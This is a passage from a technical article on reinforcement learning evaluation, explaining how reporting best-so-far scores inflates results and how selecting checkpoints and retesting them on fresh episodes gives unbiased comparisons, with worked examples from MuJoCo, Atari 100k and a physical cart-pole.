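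Echevarrieta and colleagues compared test scores and training averages with their 500-episode reference. Even very short tests came closer to it than training averages of any length they tried. The training curves were smoother than the true ones and rose too steadily, and drops in performance appeared late or weakened. On the lunar-lander game and the Swimmer task, averaging more training episodes sometimes increased the error, because the extra episodes came from policies less like the current one. The study tested only PPO, which updates its policy with the same episodes that supply the training score. The researchers suspect that this adds further bias.

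The gap between training and test scores can also depend on the environment. *MDP Playground* (2019), a set of small artificial tasks for diagnosing algorithms, added random errors to the way actions change the state. This noise lowered training scores more than test scores, so training scores could understate how much an algorithm had learned. It is unclear how far this result applies to MuJoCo.

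No fixed correction can convert training scores to test scores or the reverse, so a table that compares one algorithm's training scores with another's test scores is worthless. An author who cares about behaviour during exploration can test it separately. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divided training into 100 segments and ran two sets of test episodes in each, one with exploration noise and one without. Neither set was used for training. The difference between the two sets' scores measures how much exploration noise lowers performance, without mixing results from old and new policies.

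### Measuring instability

A curve averaged over ten runs hides most of what happens inside each run. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, propose three measures of stability within a run, which can go in a table beside the curve. Two of them start from the change between successive scores,

$$d_t = x_t - x_{t-1}$$

The first measure is the interquartile range of these changes, the distance between their 25th and 75th percentiles, within a sliding window. Working with changes removes the upward trend, which would otherwise make a fast learner look unstable. The second is the average of the worst changes, say the lowest 5 percent, and captures sudden drops. Chan and colleagues divide each change by the number of steps between tests, so that the measure does not depend on the interval. The third replaces the changes with the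 drawdown, the distance below the best score so far:

$$D_t = x_t - \max_{s \le t} x_s$$

The average of the worst drawdowns also catches a slow decline in which no single step is alarming.

With so few evaluations in the two invented runs, the two lowest values can stand in for the worst tail:

| Measure | Erratic run | Steadier run |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range of the changes | 2,100 | 300 |
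| Mean of the two worst changes | −1,350 | +300 |
| Mean of the two worst drawdowns | −1,500 | 0 |

Chan and colleagues applied the measures to MuJoCo tasks, with 30 runs per algorithm on each task, two million steps per run and a window of 100,000 steps. SAC and TD3 had similar median performance, better than that of the other three algorithms. SAC ranked as more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training, a difference that average curves alone would not have shown. When they tested each run's last policy 30 times, both algorithms did relatively poorly on consistency between episodes, so an algorithm can train steadily and still produce a policy that performs inconsistently.

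The MuJoCo measures used averages over recent training episodes, so they include each algorithm's exploration noise and understate short drops in performance. The published results are also ranks, which do not show how much steadier SAC was.

If the measures come from short tests, luck in the episodes counts as instability. With the invented episode spread of 500 points, ten episodes per test and new starts each time, a policy that never changed would show an interquartile range of about 300, as large as that of the steadier run. More episodes per test reduce this problem, though they did little for the average curve. Drawdown also depends on the number of tests, because each extra test gives the run another chance to set a high mark, so Chan and colleagues compare it only between experiments with the same test interval. They divide the measures by each algorithm's range of performance, because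 algorithms with higher scores tend to vary more.

A good stability score means little without the learning curve, because a policy that performs equally badly in every test also has no drops or drawdown.

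## Averaging the best evaluations so far

Reporting the best evaluations of each run avoids penalizing an algorithm for finding a good policy and then losing it. It also inflates the result, because some of the highest scores in any series of noisy tests are high by luck. The amount of inflation depends partly on how often the author tests and for how long, which has nothing to do with learning.

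### Who reports the best scores

In MuJoCo research, best-so-far scores appear mostly in tables, and k is usually 1. A prominent example is *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), which introduced TD3. Its learning curves show smoothed averages of the current policy's evaluations, but its main table gives the "max average return" over one million steps. The policy is tested every 5,000 steps, so each run has about 200 evaluations. *Centralized Cooperative Exploration Policy for Continuous Control Tasks* (2023) uses the same schedule and the same kind of table, with almost the same wording. In 2026, *SAVGO* still used a maximum in its main table.

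This practice is older than TD3. *Q-Prop* (2016) lists the highest average reward that each algorithm reached in its first 30,000 episodes. On HalfCheetah, DDPG has the highest score, 7,490, compared with 4,811 for the paper's own method. *Q-Prop* describes DDPG's performance as inconsistent and praises the new method for learning more steadily, but maximum scores don't measure how steadily an algorithm learns.

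Examples with k above 1 are harder to find. The nearest is *Scalable trust-region method for deep reinforcement learning using Kronecker-factored approximation* (Wu, Mansimov and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the on-policy algorithm ACKTR. Its MuJoCo table gives the "top 10 average episode rewards" within 30 million steps. According to the text, the ten episodes are consecutive, so the number is the peak of a moving average, not the mean of the ten best episodes. Wu and colleagues also kept only the best three of eight runs, which is a separate selection. For Atari games, the paper reports the last 100 episodes instead.

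Evaluation protocols on Atari vary too. For each algorithm, *ChainerRL* copied the protocol of a published paper, and it labels the protocols of DQN and Rainbow "re-eval" and those of IQN and A3C "best-eval". This is the right way to check whether a reproduction matches the published result, but the four columns shouldn't be compared with one another. Wang and Ross plot current-policy scores, smoothed over 50 test episodes, and tabulate averages over the first 1.5 million steps, without selecting the best evaluations.

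The TD3, Q-Prop and ACKTR papers use a maximum, but their experimental sections don't explain why. Later authors may use one simply to make their results comparable with earlier ones.

The TD3 paper also contains a second table, made for a different purpose, that reports the mean of the last ten evaluations. Comparing the two tables shows how much the choice of measure matters. Each cell below gives the maximum, then the mean of the last ten evaluations. The re-tuned DDPG is the paper's own improved version of the older DDPG algorithm.

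| Task | TD3 | Standard DDPG | Re-tuned DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,637 / 9,533 | 3,306 / 3,163 | 8,577 / 8,401 |
| Hopper | 3,564 / 3,305 | 2,020 / 1,732 | 1,860 / 1,062 |
| Walker2d | 4,683 / 4,565 | 1,844 / 1,521 | 3,098 / 2,362 |
| Ant | 4,372 / 4,185 | 1,005 / 816 | 889 / 564 |

For TD3, the maximum is between 1 and 8 percent higher than the late average. For the re-tuned DDPG, it is 75 percent higher on Hopper and 58 percent on Ant. The maximum therefore favors the less stable algorithm, which here is TD3's competitor. TD3 leads both versions of DDPG on all four tasks under either statistic, but its lead is always smaller under the maximum. On Hopper, its lead over the re-tuned DDPG is 1,704 points by the maximum and 2,243 by the late average.

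The table cannot show how much of each gap is due to luck. DDPG's maximum of 1,860 and late average of 1,062 on Hopper could mean that it learned a good policy and then lost it, or that its scores fluctuated widely and one test in each run happened to go well.

### Reasons to use it

The strongest reason to average the best evaluations is that saving a copy of a policy is easy, so a team that trains in a simulator can keep every checkpoint and install the best one. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) keeps the checkpoint with the best average over its worst outcomes, then tests that checkpoint on 100 episodes and reports the result of the later test.

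Best-so-far scores also depend less on when training stops. When only the current score counted, the lead switched between the two invented Hopper runs from one evaluation to the next. Under the top-3 average, the erratic run leads from the second evaluation onward.

Values of k above 1 give some protection against a fluke. If four evaluations score 3,000 and a fifth scores 4,000 by luck, the maximum is 4,000 but the top-5 average is 3,200.

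The practical argument supports saving the best policy, but not publishing the score used to select it. A long run will contain several flukes, so an average of the five highest scores will be mostly an average of flukes. Selecting the best policy also takes simulated steps that the horizontal axis leaves out. If the tests decide which policy to keep, they are part of the method. On HalfCheetah, 200 tests of ten episodes take two million steps, so a method reported as training for one million steps has used three million.

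### How much luck adds

Suppose that a policy has stopped changing, so that all its evaluations have the same true mean μ, and differ only by chance, with standard deviation s. If there are two evaluations, the higher one equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average is right on average, but the distance is never negative, so the maximum comes out too high. For scores that follow a bell curve, the expected distance is 2s/√π, which gives

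$$E[\max(x_1, x_2)] = \mu + \frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx \mu + 0.56\,s$$

With J independent evaluations, the highest lies at z standard deviations above the mean when one of them lands there and the other J − 1 land below. Adding up over all possible values of z gives

$$E[\max] = \mu + c\,s, \qquad c = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, J\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{J-1}\,dz$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the share of the curve below z. For top-k averaging, c is the average of the expected positions of the k highest scores. Anyone can check the values with a few lines of code that draw J random numbers from a standard bell curve, average the k highest, and repeat the draw many times.

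| Number of evaluations | Maximum (k = 1) | Top-5 average | Top-10 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 s | 0.74 s | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 s | 2.02 s | 1.73 s |
| 1,000 | 3.24 s | 2.86 s | 2.65 s |

With 100 evaluations, averaging the top 5 instead of taking the maximum removes only about a fifth of the error. The top-10 average has no error with ten evaluations, because it includes all of them, but its error grows as evaluations are added. If an author instead averages a fixed share of the evaluations, the error levels off, at 2.06 s for the top 5 percent. This makes scores from different test schedules easier to compare, though they are all still too high.

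The other factor, s, depends on the length of each test. For an unchanging policy, the only variation comes from the episodes, and s is the standard deviation of single episodes divided by √m, with m episodes per test. Take a Hopper policy with a true mean of 3,000 and the single-episode spread of 500 from the earlier example, and give it 1,000 test episodes in total:

| How the author divides 1,000 test episodes | s | Expected maximum | Expected top-5 average |
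|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tests of 100 episodes | 50 | 3,080 | 3,040 |
| 100 tests of 10 episodes | 158 | 3,400 | 3,320 |
| 1,000 tests of 1 episode | 500 | 4,620 | 4,430 |

The policy and the total amount of testing are the same in every row. The score rises by half only because the author tests more often and more briefly. A current-policy score would have an expected value of 3,000 in all three rows, but it would be noisier in the lower rows.

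Vague descriptions of the test therefore matter more for a maximum than for an average. *Sample-based Distributional Policy Gradient* (2020) tabulates the average of each run's maximal return. It describes a single test episode every 5,000 steps in one place, but gives 100 episodes in the table's caption. The two descriptions may refer to different parts of the results. A reader who applied the wrong one to the table would misestimate both s and the upward error by a factor of ten.

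The error also depends on whether averaging across runs comes before or after finding the peak. *Sample-based Distributional Policy Gradient* finds the peak of each run and then averages the peaks, so adding runs does not reduce the error. Averaging ten runs first and then finding the peak of the average curve shrinks the chance variation within runs by a factor of √10 before the peak is chosen. With 200 tests of ten episodes, the error for the unchanging Hopper policy would be about 430 points in the first case and 140 in the second. The phrase "Max average return over 10 trials" in the TD3 table could describe either calculation.

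The phrase "top 10 average episode rewards" is similarly ambiguous, because it could refer to the ten best single episodes or the best ten consecutive episodes. Wu and colleagues include the word "consecutive" in their text but not in their caption. A Hopper policy that never falls completes 30,000 episodes in 30 million steps. In an idealised case where the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500, the ten best single episodes would average about 1,800 points above the true mean, while the best ten consecutive episodes would average only about 600 above it.

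### When scores have a ceiling

Real returns often do not follow a bell curve. Hopper episodes last at most 1,000 steps, which limits the return of a policy with a steady gait, so most of its variation comes from falls. Suppose one policy earns 3,500 when it stays up and 500 when it falls, and it falls in one episode out of ten. Its true mean is 3,200. A second policy that never falls and always earns 3,400 is better by 200 points.

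In a test of ten episodes, the first policy has a 35 percent chance of not falling at all, so it will score a perfect 3,500 in about 35 of 100 tests. Its maximum, top-5 average and top-10 average will almost certainly all be 3,500, and it will rank above the policy that never falls. The bell-curve formula would give a maximum of about 3,900, which this policy cannot reach. A ceiling therefore limits the error in points, but the ranking can still be wrong, because the top-k score here measures how well the robot hops when it does not fall.

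### Related checkpoints and rising scores

The multipliers apply to independent evaluations with the same true mean. In a real run, neighbouring checkpoints are similar, and the policy improves during at least part of training.

If the policy drifts slowly up and down, 20 successive tests may all fall in the same good spell. They then provide far fewer than 20 separate chances to find a high point, so real oscillation raises the maximum by less than you would expect from the table. But if each test uses new starting positions, luck in the test episodes is independent from test to test, even when the policy has hardly changed. Testing every 1,000 steps instead of every 5,000 therefore finds few new policies but provides five times as many chances for a lucky score. Using the same starting positions in every test makes the luck partly common to all checkpoints, so taking the maximum selects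 less for luck. However, as described earlier, a small fixed set of positions may suit one gait.

A rising trend also reduces the number of evaluations that could produce the highest score. If a run climbs for 150 evaluations and then stays level for 50, the early scores are too low to be the maximum. The expected maximum is then about 2.25 s above the plateau, the value for 50 evaluations, rather than 2.75 s, the value for 200.

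This gives fast learners an extra advantage. Suppose two algorithms settle at the same true score, with s = 200, but the first gets there after 20 tests and the second after 150. The first then has 180 chances at a lucky score and the second has 50, so the first algorithm's maximum will be about 90 points higher on average. A reader of the table would conclude that the first algorithm learned a better policy, when it only learned faster.

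Top-k averages can also be too low because they lag behind steady improvement. If scores rise by 20 points per test with little noise, the top-5 average is 40 points below the current score. This lag may outweigh the upward effect of lucky scores early in training, but not later. A top-k curve can therefore start below the true curve and finish above it, which makes the improvement look larger than it was.

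### A line that can only rise

Once a run has k evaluations, its top-k line cannot fall, as the example with six evaluations showed. An algorithm that collapses permanently halfway through training therefore ends with a flat line, like one that reached its limit and stayed there. On Centipede, Sarsa lost 90 percent of its score, and a top-k line would not have shown the drop.

Maximum scores in tables also don't show how long an algorithm performed well. *ChainerRL* reports a maximum of 3,566 for DDPG on Hopper, close to TD3's 3,663. The corresponding DDPG figure in the TD3 paper is 1,860. Differences in code or settings probably explain the gap between the two DDPG results. The higher-scoring DDPG could have hopped well for most of the run or reached that level only briefly, as the re-tuned version in the TD3 paper may have done.

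The line can also rise when the policy isn't improving. For the unchanging Hopper policy with ten episodes per test, the expected maximum is 3,240 after ten tests, 3,400 after 100 and 3,510 after 1,000. The curve climbs quickly and then more slowly, as it does when an algorithm is learning successfully.

The shaded band around such a curve is also misleading. The maximum of 100 independent scores has a standard deviation of about 0.43 s, so the part of the spread that comes from test luck and oscillation shrinks by more than half, though lasting differences between runs remain. The plotted line is less accurate than a current-policy curve, but its narrower band makes it look more precise.

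Long runs can also hide differences in learning speed. In the table by Wu and colleagues, ACKTR and an older method, A2C, have almost identical best scores on Hopper, 3,915.9 and 3,915.3. But ACKTR needed 17,033 episodes to reach a score of 2,000, while A2C needed 33,481. If the paper had reported only the best scores, the two algorithms would have looked almost the same.

### Two algorithms, three answers

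The following example combines these effects. Algorithm A has levelled off at a mean score of 3,000, and its evaluations have a standard deviation of 100. Algorithm B has levelled off at 2,900, with a standard deviation of 300. Each has 100 independent evaluations. For both algorithms, 36 percent of the variance comes from real changes in the policy's performance and 64 percent from luck in the test episodes.

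For the current policy, the expected scores are the two means, and A leads by 100. For the top-5 average, the multiplier is 2.02:

A: 3,000 + 2.02 × 100 = 3,202

B: 2,900 + 2.02 × 300 = 3,506

Now B leads by 304. B gains 606 points from the selection and A gains 202, because selection rewards variation whatever its source.

Finally, suppose that the author runs the selected checkpoints again on new episodes. The real part of their advantage will return, but the luck will not. If ρ is the real share of the variance, a checkpoint that scored x has an expected true score of

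$$E[\text{true score} \mid x] = \mu + \rho\,(x - \mu)$$

With ρ = 0.36, A's five checkpoints keep 73 of their 202 extra points, and B's keep 218 of their 606.

| What the author reports | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 3,000 | 2,900 | A by 100 |
| Top-5 average | 3,202 | 3,506 | B by 304 |
| The same five checkpoints on new episodes | 3,073 | 3,118 | B by 45 |

A's lead of 100 applies to a user who will stop training at an arbitrary moment and use the current policy, and B's lead of 45 applies to one who saves checkpoints and will install one of the top five at random. A user who installs only the highest scorer does slightly better with either algorithm, with expected true scores of 3,090 for A and 3,171 for B. Averaging the top five therefore understates the benefit of saving the best policy, even though that benefit was the main reason for using the method.

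The lead of 304 correctly identifies which algorithm produced the five highest scores in the test records, but no user will experience that lead. The 3,506 is an average over five different networks, and a robot can run only one of them at a time. It is also 388 points above the average score of those five networks when they are retested. A's figure is too high by 129. In general, this excess is (1 − ρ) × c × s, so it grows with the number of tests, the spread of the scores and the share of that spread that is due to luck.

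B could have overtaken A with a smaller spread. Each point of standard deviation adds 2.02 points to the score, so a standard deviation 50 points larger than A's is enough to cancel A's lead of 100. Differences of that size are plausible in MuJoCo, where one algorithm's runs may be smooth and another's jagged.

If each test had ten times as many episodes, B's top-5 average would fall by 211 points, from 3,506 to 3,295. But the selected policies would be better, with an expected true score of 3,235 instead of 3,118, because longer tests would identify good policies more reliably. An author who published only the top-5 average would therefore report a lower score despite choosing better policies.

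All these figures are expected values under the bell-curve assumption. In any one pair of runs, chance could reverse the small lead of 45.

### CURL and SUNRISE

The best evidence that this has misled researchers comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). It studied Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an algorithm only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 games. The study trained several algorithms 100 times per game. Its standard score for a run was the average return over 100 episodes after training had ended.

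The algorithm CURL learns from unlabelled screen images as well as game rewards. Its published scores were higher than those of its baseline, an older method called DER, but the CURL paper had reported the maximum of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way, its results were far above those published for CURL. When they scored both algorithms at the end of training, the evidence strongly favoured DER, though the real difference between the algorithms was smaller than the effect of changing the protocol.

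Ten evaluations are few by MuJoCo standards. The multiplier for ten independent scores is 1.54, and it should be lower on Atari 100k, where an algorithm is still improving for much of its short training. Yet the inflation was enough to reverse the order of the algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues attribute it to noise in the evaluations and to real ups and downs in the agent's performance, but they do not separate the two. The experiment therefore does not show how far the scores of DER's best checkpoints would have dropped in a second test.

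Some of DER's lead over CURL may come from how Agarwal and colleagues implemented DER. They wrote their own version and reduced the number of future steps over which it adds up rewards from 20 to 10, so it may be better than the original. This does not affect the comparison of the two protocols on DER, because the algorithm is the same in both.

SUNRISE's reported scores take a maximum over settings instead of checkpoints. The SUNRISE paper tested eight configurations on every game, with three runs each, and reported the best configuration for each game. To measure the effect of this procedure alone, Agarwal and colleagues applied it to DER with a dummy setting that changed nothing, so the eight "configurations" were groups of runs that differed only by chance. Picking the best group for each game raised DER's score enough to explain much of SUNRISE's reported improvement over DER.

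The order-statistics formula gives a rough estimate of the gain. The highest of eight independent scores is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. Each score here is a mean of three runs, so its standard deviation is the standard deviation between runs divided by √3. The gain is therefore about 0.82 of the standard deviation between runs on every game, and because it is always positive, averaging over 26 games does not remove it. Real configurations also differ in quality, so some of SUNRISE's gain may have been genuine. A dummy setting shows only how much an author could gain by choosing among identical configurations.

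Agarwal and colleagues argue that running an algorithm N times and keeping only the best result is a new algorithm that uses N times the resources. This is their reply to the common defence that a user could also pick the best of several runs. Taking one maximum tests the new algorithm only once, and its results vary too, so the whole set of N runs has to be repeated several times. Much the same applies to checkpoints. Training, testing 200 times and keeping the best checkpoint is a sensible method, but a fair comparison has to count the resources used for testing, repeat the whole procedure over several runs, and score each selected policy on episodes that weren't used to select it.

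Experienced researchers also followed this practice. The papers that Agarwal and colleagues cite for reporting the maximum score during training include one that Agarwal had co-written a year earlier.

### Best scores as a diagnostic

Best-so-far curves are still useful for showing when a search found something better. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly revise a policy within a fixed budget of episodes, plots the best score so far on hidden tests. It computes these curves after each run, and the agent never sees the scores. A jump marks when a better candidate appeared, and a flat stretch shows that more episodes brought no improvement. The MiniGrid tasks, which take place on small grid maps, often show a few sharp jumps, while the MuJoCo tasks show smaller, more gradual gains. The timing of the jumps is more useful than their height, which can include luck, and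 a very small jump may be entirely luck.

Comparing an agent's best experience with its current policy can help to explain why learning has stalled. Berseth, a researcher at the Université de Montréal, proposes measuring the gap

gap = average return of the best 5 percent of episodes so far − average return of the current policy.

If the gap is large, the agent has already found good behaviour but has failed to learn from it, so better exploration alone may not help. If the gap is small and both scores are poor, the agent has probably never found good behaviour. Berseth first tried a stricter test, comparing DQN's learned policy with its single best episode in a simplified Space Invaders game with no randomness. The policy fell far short of that episode, and luck cannot explain the difference because repeating the same actions in such a game gives the same return. Berseth also reports large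 gaps in many harder environments, such as PPO on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and finds that they do not shrink with more training. HalfCheetah, which Berseth groups with the tasks that most algorithms can now solve, is an exception. Adding a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations widened the gaps.

In a task with randomness, part of the gap is again selection error. If a policy never changes and its returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 500, the best 5 percent of episodes average 1,030 points above the mean, although the agent has nothing left to learn from them. An exploration bonus makes behaviour more varied, so it could widen the gap in the same way without making the agent worse at learning. Computing the same 5 percent average from fresh episodes of the current policy provides a check. Only the amount by which the original average exceeds the fresh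 one suggests that the agent once did something its current policy cannot.

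## Selecting a checkpoint and testing it again

An author can credit an algorithm with its best policy without inflating the score by using two separate sets of test episodes. One set decides which checkpoint to keep, and the other supplies the number to report. The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Before the first run, fix how often to test, how many episodes each test has and which statistic decides. Use the same rule for every algorithm.
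2. During training, test the current policy at each interval. If it beats the saved policy's score, save it in place of the old one.
3. When training ends, run the saved policy on perhaps 100 new episodes, from starting positions that played no part in the selection. Report this mean, even if it is disappointing.
4. Run the last policy on the same 100 episodes and report its mean too.
5. Do this for every run, and average over runs.
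6. Add the selection episodes to the training budget.

Call the true score of checkpoint j θ_j, its score in the selection test x_j and its score on the new episodes y_j. If the selection test picks checkpoint s, then

$$E[y_s \mid s] = \theta_s, \qquad E[x_s] \ge \max_j \theta_j \ge \theta_s$$

The equality holds because luck in the new episodes is independent of which checkpoint was selected. The first inequality follows from the upward error of a maximum, described earlier. The second holds because the selected checkpoint cannot be better than the best one.

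If an author dislikes the new result and tries the runner-up instead, they have used the second set of episodes for selection too, so they need a third set for the reported score.

Researchers can use the same method to produce a learning curve by testing the currently saved policy on new episodes at each point. Unlike a top-k line, this curve can fall, because a policy that scored well by luck sometimes replaces a better one.

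The episodes used to select a checkpoint count towards the budget, but the final 100 do not, because they only measure the result. On HalfCheetah, running five selection episodes every 25,000 steps adds 200,000 steps to a million-step run. For a fair comparison, an algorithm that keeps its last policy may therefore train for 1.2 million steps.

### How much the last policy loses

Many software libraries simply return the last policy. To find out what this default costs, Echevarrieta and colleagues used the PPO experiment described earlier, with 30 runs on each of seven tasks. Two of the tasks, LunarLanderContinuous and BipedalWalker, use Box2D, a simpler two-dimensional physics engine. The other five are the MuJoCo tasks Swimmer, Hopper, Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Taking each policy's average from the 500 starting states as its true score, the researchers compared three ways of choosing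 a policy:

- "Last" keeps the policy held when training stops.
- "Train" keeps the policy with the highest average return over the latest 50 training episodes.
- "Validation" keeps the policy with the highest mean over five separate test episodes. It uses the same five starting states throughout a run, none of them among the 500, and limits testing to about 20 percent of the time spent on learning.

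Write f_t for the true score of the policy at iteration t, f*_t for the best true score up to then, and f̄_t for the average so far. Degradation, which the first section gave in words, is

$$\delta_t = \frac{f^*_t - f_t}{f^*_t - \min(f_t, \bar{f}_t)}$$

Accuracy describes how good the chosen policy is, on a scale from the worst policy of the run to the best:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{f_{\text{chosen}} - f_{\text{worst}}}{f^*_{t+t'} - f_{\text{worst}}}$$

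For validation, t′ is the number of further training iterations that could have been run in the time spent on testing. It is zero for the other two rules. Validation therefore loses accuracy if the extra training would have produced a better policy.

Efficiency is the share of training that had passed when the run first reached the chosen policy's score:

$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{\text{first iteration with a score of at least } f_{\text{chosen}}}{t}$$

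If the scores from the erratic Hopper run earlier (300, 1,500, 3,000, 900, 2,700 and 2,100) are treated as true, the best is 3,000 and the average is 1,750, so the degradation at the end is 900 / 1,250 = 0.72. Keeping the last policy gives an accuracy of 1,800 / 2,700 = 0.67. Saving the 3,000-point policy gives an accuracy of 1, unless the time spent testing would have produced a better policy. If it would have produced a seventh policy scoring 3,300, the accuracy is 2,700 / 3,000 = 0.90.

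Efficiency is 0.5 either way, because the third policy already matched or exceeded both choices. Low efficiency can therefore result from a bad choice or from training long after the best policy appeared. On Hopper, PPO levelled off after about a third of the run on average, so even a perfect choice would often have had low efficiency.

Besides the four medians given earlier, which ran from 0.02 on the lunar lander to 0.44 on Walker2d, median degradation was 0.10 on BipedalWalker, 0.12 on Swimmer and 0.30 on Ant. The researchers also divided each run into an early, a middle and a late phase, which makes 21 combinations of task and phase. The table counts those in which the median reached at least 0.75:

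| Rule | High accuracy | High efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 20 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Train | 20 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| Validation | 21 of 21 | 19 of 21 |

On accuracy, the default looks nearly as good as validation. Its one failure came in the early phase of Ant, when few people would stop training anyway. Direct comparisons between the chosen policies favour validation more clearly. These are the percentages of comparisons that each rule won, leaving out ties:

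| Degradation | Validation beats last | Validation beats train | Train beats last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 66 | 75 | 44 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 95 | 88 | 61 |
| Above 0.75 | 100 | 92 | 80 |

The 100 percent is less impressive than it looks because high degradation means, by definition, that the last policy is far worse than the best one, so almost any sensible rule will beat it. High degradation was also uncommon, with the median below 0.5 in 18 of the 21 combinations. Over all comparisons, validation did better in about 66 percent, tied in 8 percent, and did worse in roughly a quarter.

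Win rates also do not measure how many points separate the policies. When degradation is low, a win may add very few points. But an accuracy of 0.75 can still mean a large loss. If the worst Hopper policy scores 20 and the best 3,000, a policy with this accuracy scores about 2,250. That is about 750 points below the best, a larger gap than the 441 points between TD3 and SAC on Hopper after a million steps in the results of Fujimoto and colleagues. Keeping the last policy may thus be good enough for someone who needs a robot that hops, yet still change which of two algorithms ranks higher in a table.

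The setup limits how far these figures apply elsewhere. PPO was the only algorithm tested. Off-policy methods usually change the policy at every step, so periodic tests would examine a much smaller share of their policies. Echevarrieta and colleagues also trained for 50% longer than the default and turned off observation rescaling on every task, although the tuned settings they used included it for some. Either change could have altered the amount of degradation. They chose the settings for the validation and train rules based on accuracy in the same runs they later used for the comparison, which gives both rules an advantage over last. This advantage is probably very small, since the best settings for individual tasks were hardly more accurate than the common ones.

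### Why training scores choose poorly

The train rule requires nothing extra, but it behaved much like the default, and the two tied in 31 percent of comparisons. One likely reason is that training averages rise too smoothly, as described earlier. If the average keeps rising, the newest policy always has the highest average, so the rule keeps choosing it.

The average can even rise while the policy gets worse. Suppose it covers four episodes with returns of 1,000, 3,000, 3,000 and 3,000, so it equals 2,500. If the next policy earns 2,500, the 1,000 drops out of the window, the average rises to 2,875, and the rule replaces a 3,000-point policy with a 2,500-point one.

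PPO may add to the problem because it uses the same episodes for updates and for scores. An update can fit chance features of those episodes, so their returns may overestimate how well the resulting policy performs. Echevarrieta and colleagues compare this with overfitting, in which a model does better on its training data than on new data. Their experiment does not separate this effect from the delay caused by averaging over older policies.

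### Many short tests or a few long ones

A selection test can be much shorter than a test meant for publication, because testing the chosen checkpoint again removes the inflation in its score. The selection test only has to find a good policy. With a fixed total number of episodes, longer tests measure each checkpoint more reliably, but fewer checkpoints can be tested.

Take a Hopper run that has levelled off at a mean of 3,000, with the invented values used earlier: a standard deviation of 300 for real oscillation between checkpoints, and 500 for single episodes. The author can afford 200 selection episodes, divided into J tests of m episodes. By the same reasoning that gave the retest scores of algorithms A and B, the chosen policy's expected true score is

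$$\mu + c_J \, \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{osc}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{osc}} + \sigma^2_{\text{ep}}/m}}$$

where c_J is the multiplier for the highest of J scores.

| How the author divides 200 episodes | Winning score in the selection test | Same policy on new episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tests of 1 episode | 4,600 | 3,420 |
| 40 tests of 5 episodes | 3,810 | 3,520 |
| 20 tests of 10 episodes | 3,630 | 3,500 |
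| 10 tests of 20 episodes | 3,490 | 3,430 |
| 4 tests of 50 episodes | 3,320 | 3,300 |

Five episodes per test give the best policy here, although the selected checkpoint's score is 290 points too high. With fifty episodes, the score is almost unbiased but the selected policy is worse. The best number of episodes depends on the assumed spreads. The formula also treats checkpoints as independent, although neighbouring checkpoints are not. If the run were still improving, later checkpoints would tend to be better.

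Echevarrieta and colleagues found a similar pattern in their data. They tried between 5 and 500 episodes per test and limited testing time to 5, 10, 15 or 20 percent. Under a fixed limit, using more episodes per test tended to lower accuracy, because the tests were further apart and missed good policies. Their best overall setting was five episodes per test with the 20 percent limit.

With a fixed schedule, the total testing time is hard to predict, because policies that soon fall over take less time to test than good ones. On the MuJoCo tasks, most of the fixed schedules they tried used more than 20 percent of the learning time. They therefore wrote a version that adjusts itself. Before each possible test, it cautiously estimates how long the test will take, based on the longest test episode so far, and runs it only if the total testing time would stay within the limit. This version tested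 nearly every policy on the two Box2D tasks, and fewer, at irregular intervals, on the harder tasks.

The 20 percent refers to computing time, including the time for updating the networks, and not to environment steps. An author who compares sample efficiency has to count the steps of the selection episodes separately. They may come to more than 20 percent, since a test step takes less computing time than a training step.

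Selection also matters to anyone who stops weak runs early. In successive halving, a researcher starts many runs, repeatedly drops the worse half and gives the freed resources to the rest. In a preliminary trial with 30 runs per task, selecting by the last or train rule gave more of the budget to poor policies than selecting by true scores would have. On Walker2d, the policy selected as best across all runs under these rules had a median accuracy below 0.75, while validation with the adjustable schedule stayed close to 1.

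### A pole on a real cart

Running 500 test episodes for every policy is impractical on hardware. In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) used a modernised version of neural fitted Q-iteration, a forerunner of DQN, to train a controller on a physical cart-pole, a motor-driven cart that has to swing up a hanging pole and balance it. They made five runs of 500 episodes of up to 20 seconds each. After every training episode they ran one test episode without exploration, so testing took as much time as training.

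Training scores would not have been enough to find a good policy. With only one action in twenty chosen at random, the pole still fell regularly, even under policies that could balance it for minutes without random actions.

In the fifth run, the policy after 74 training episodes had the best single test. Lange and colleagues then chose four later candidates that had also looked good, and gave all five policies five more tests of up to four minutes each. Three of the five show how the ranking changed:

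| Policy after | Steps until the pole stays up | Average tilt while balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 74 episodes | 76 ± 11 | 1.68° ± 0.07° |
| 105 episodes | 845 ± 1,446 | 1.48° ± 0.05° |
| 134 episodes | 71 ± 10 | 1.24° ± 0.06° |

Policy 74 had needed only 59 steps in its original test. Policy 105 had looked fine too, but in several of the longer tests it dropped the pole after balancing it for a while. The researchers chose policy 134. Its speed advantage over policy 74 is well within the variation between tests, but its tilt is clearly smaller.

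The single short tests were subject to luck, and they also favoured early policies. Each test started as soon as the network update had finished, with the cart wherever training had left it. The updates took longer as data accumulated, so the pole had more time to stop swinging, and later policies faced a harder start. Averaging more tests of the same kind would not have removed this bias, but giving every checkpoint equivalent starting conditions would have.

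The last policy would have been a poor choice in this experiment. After about 200 episodes, most policies regularly let the pole leave the upright range, dropped it or drifted away from the centre of the track.

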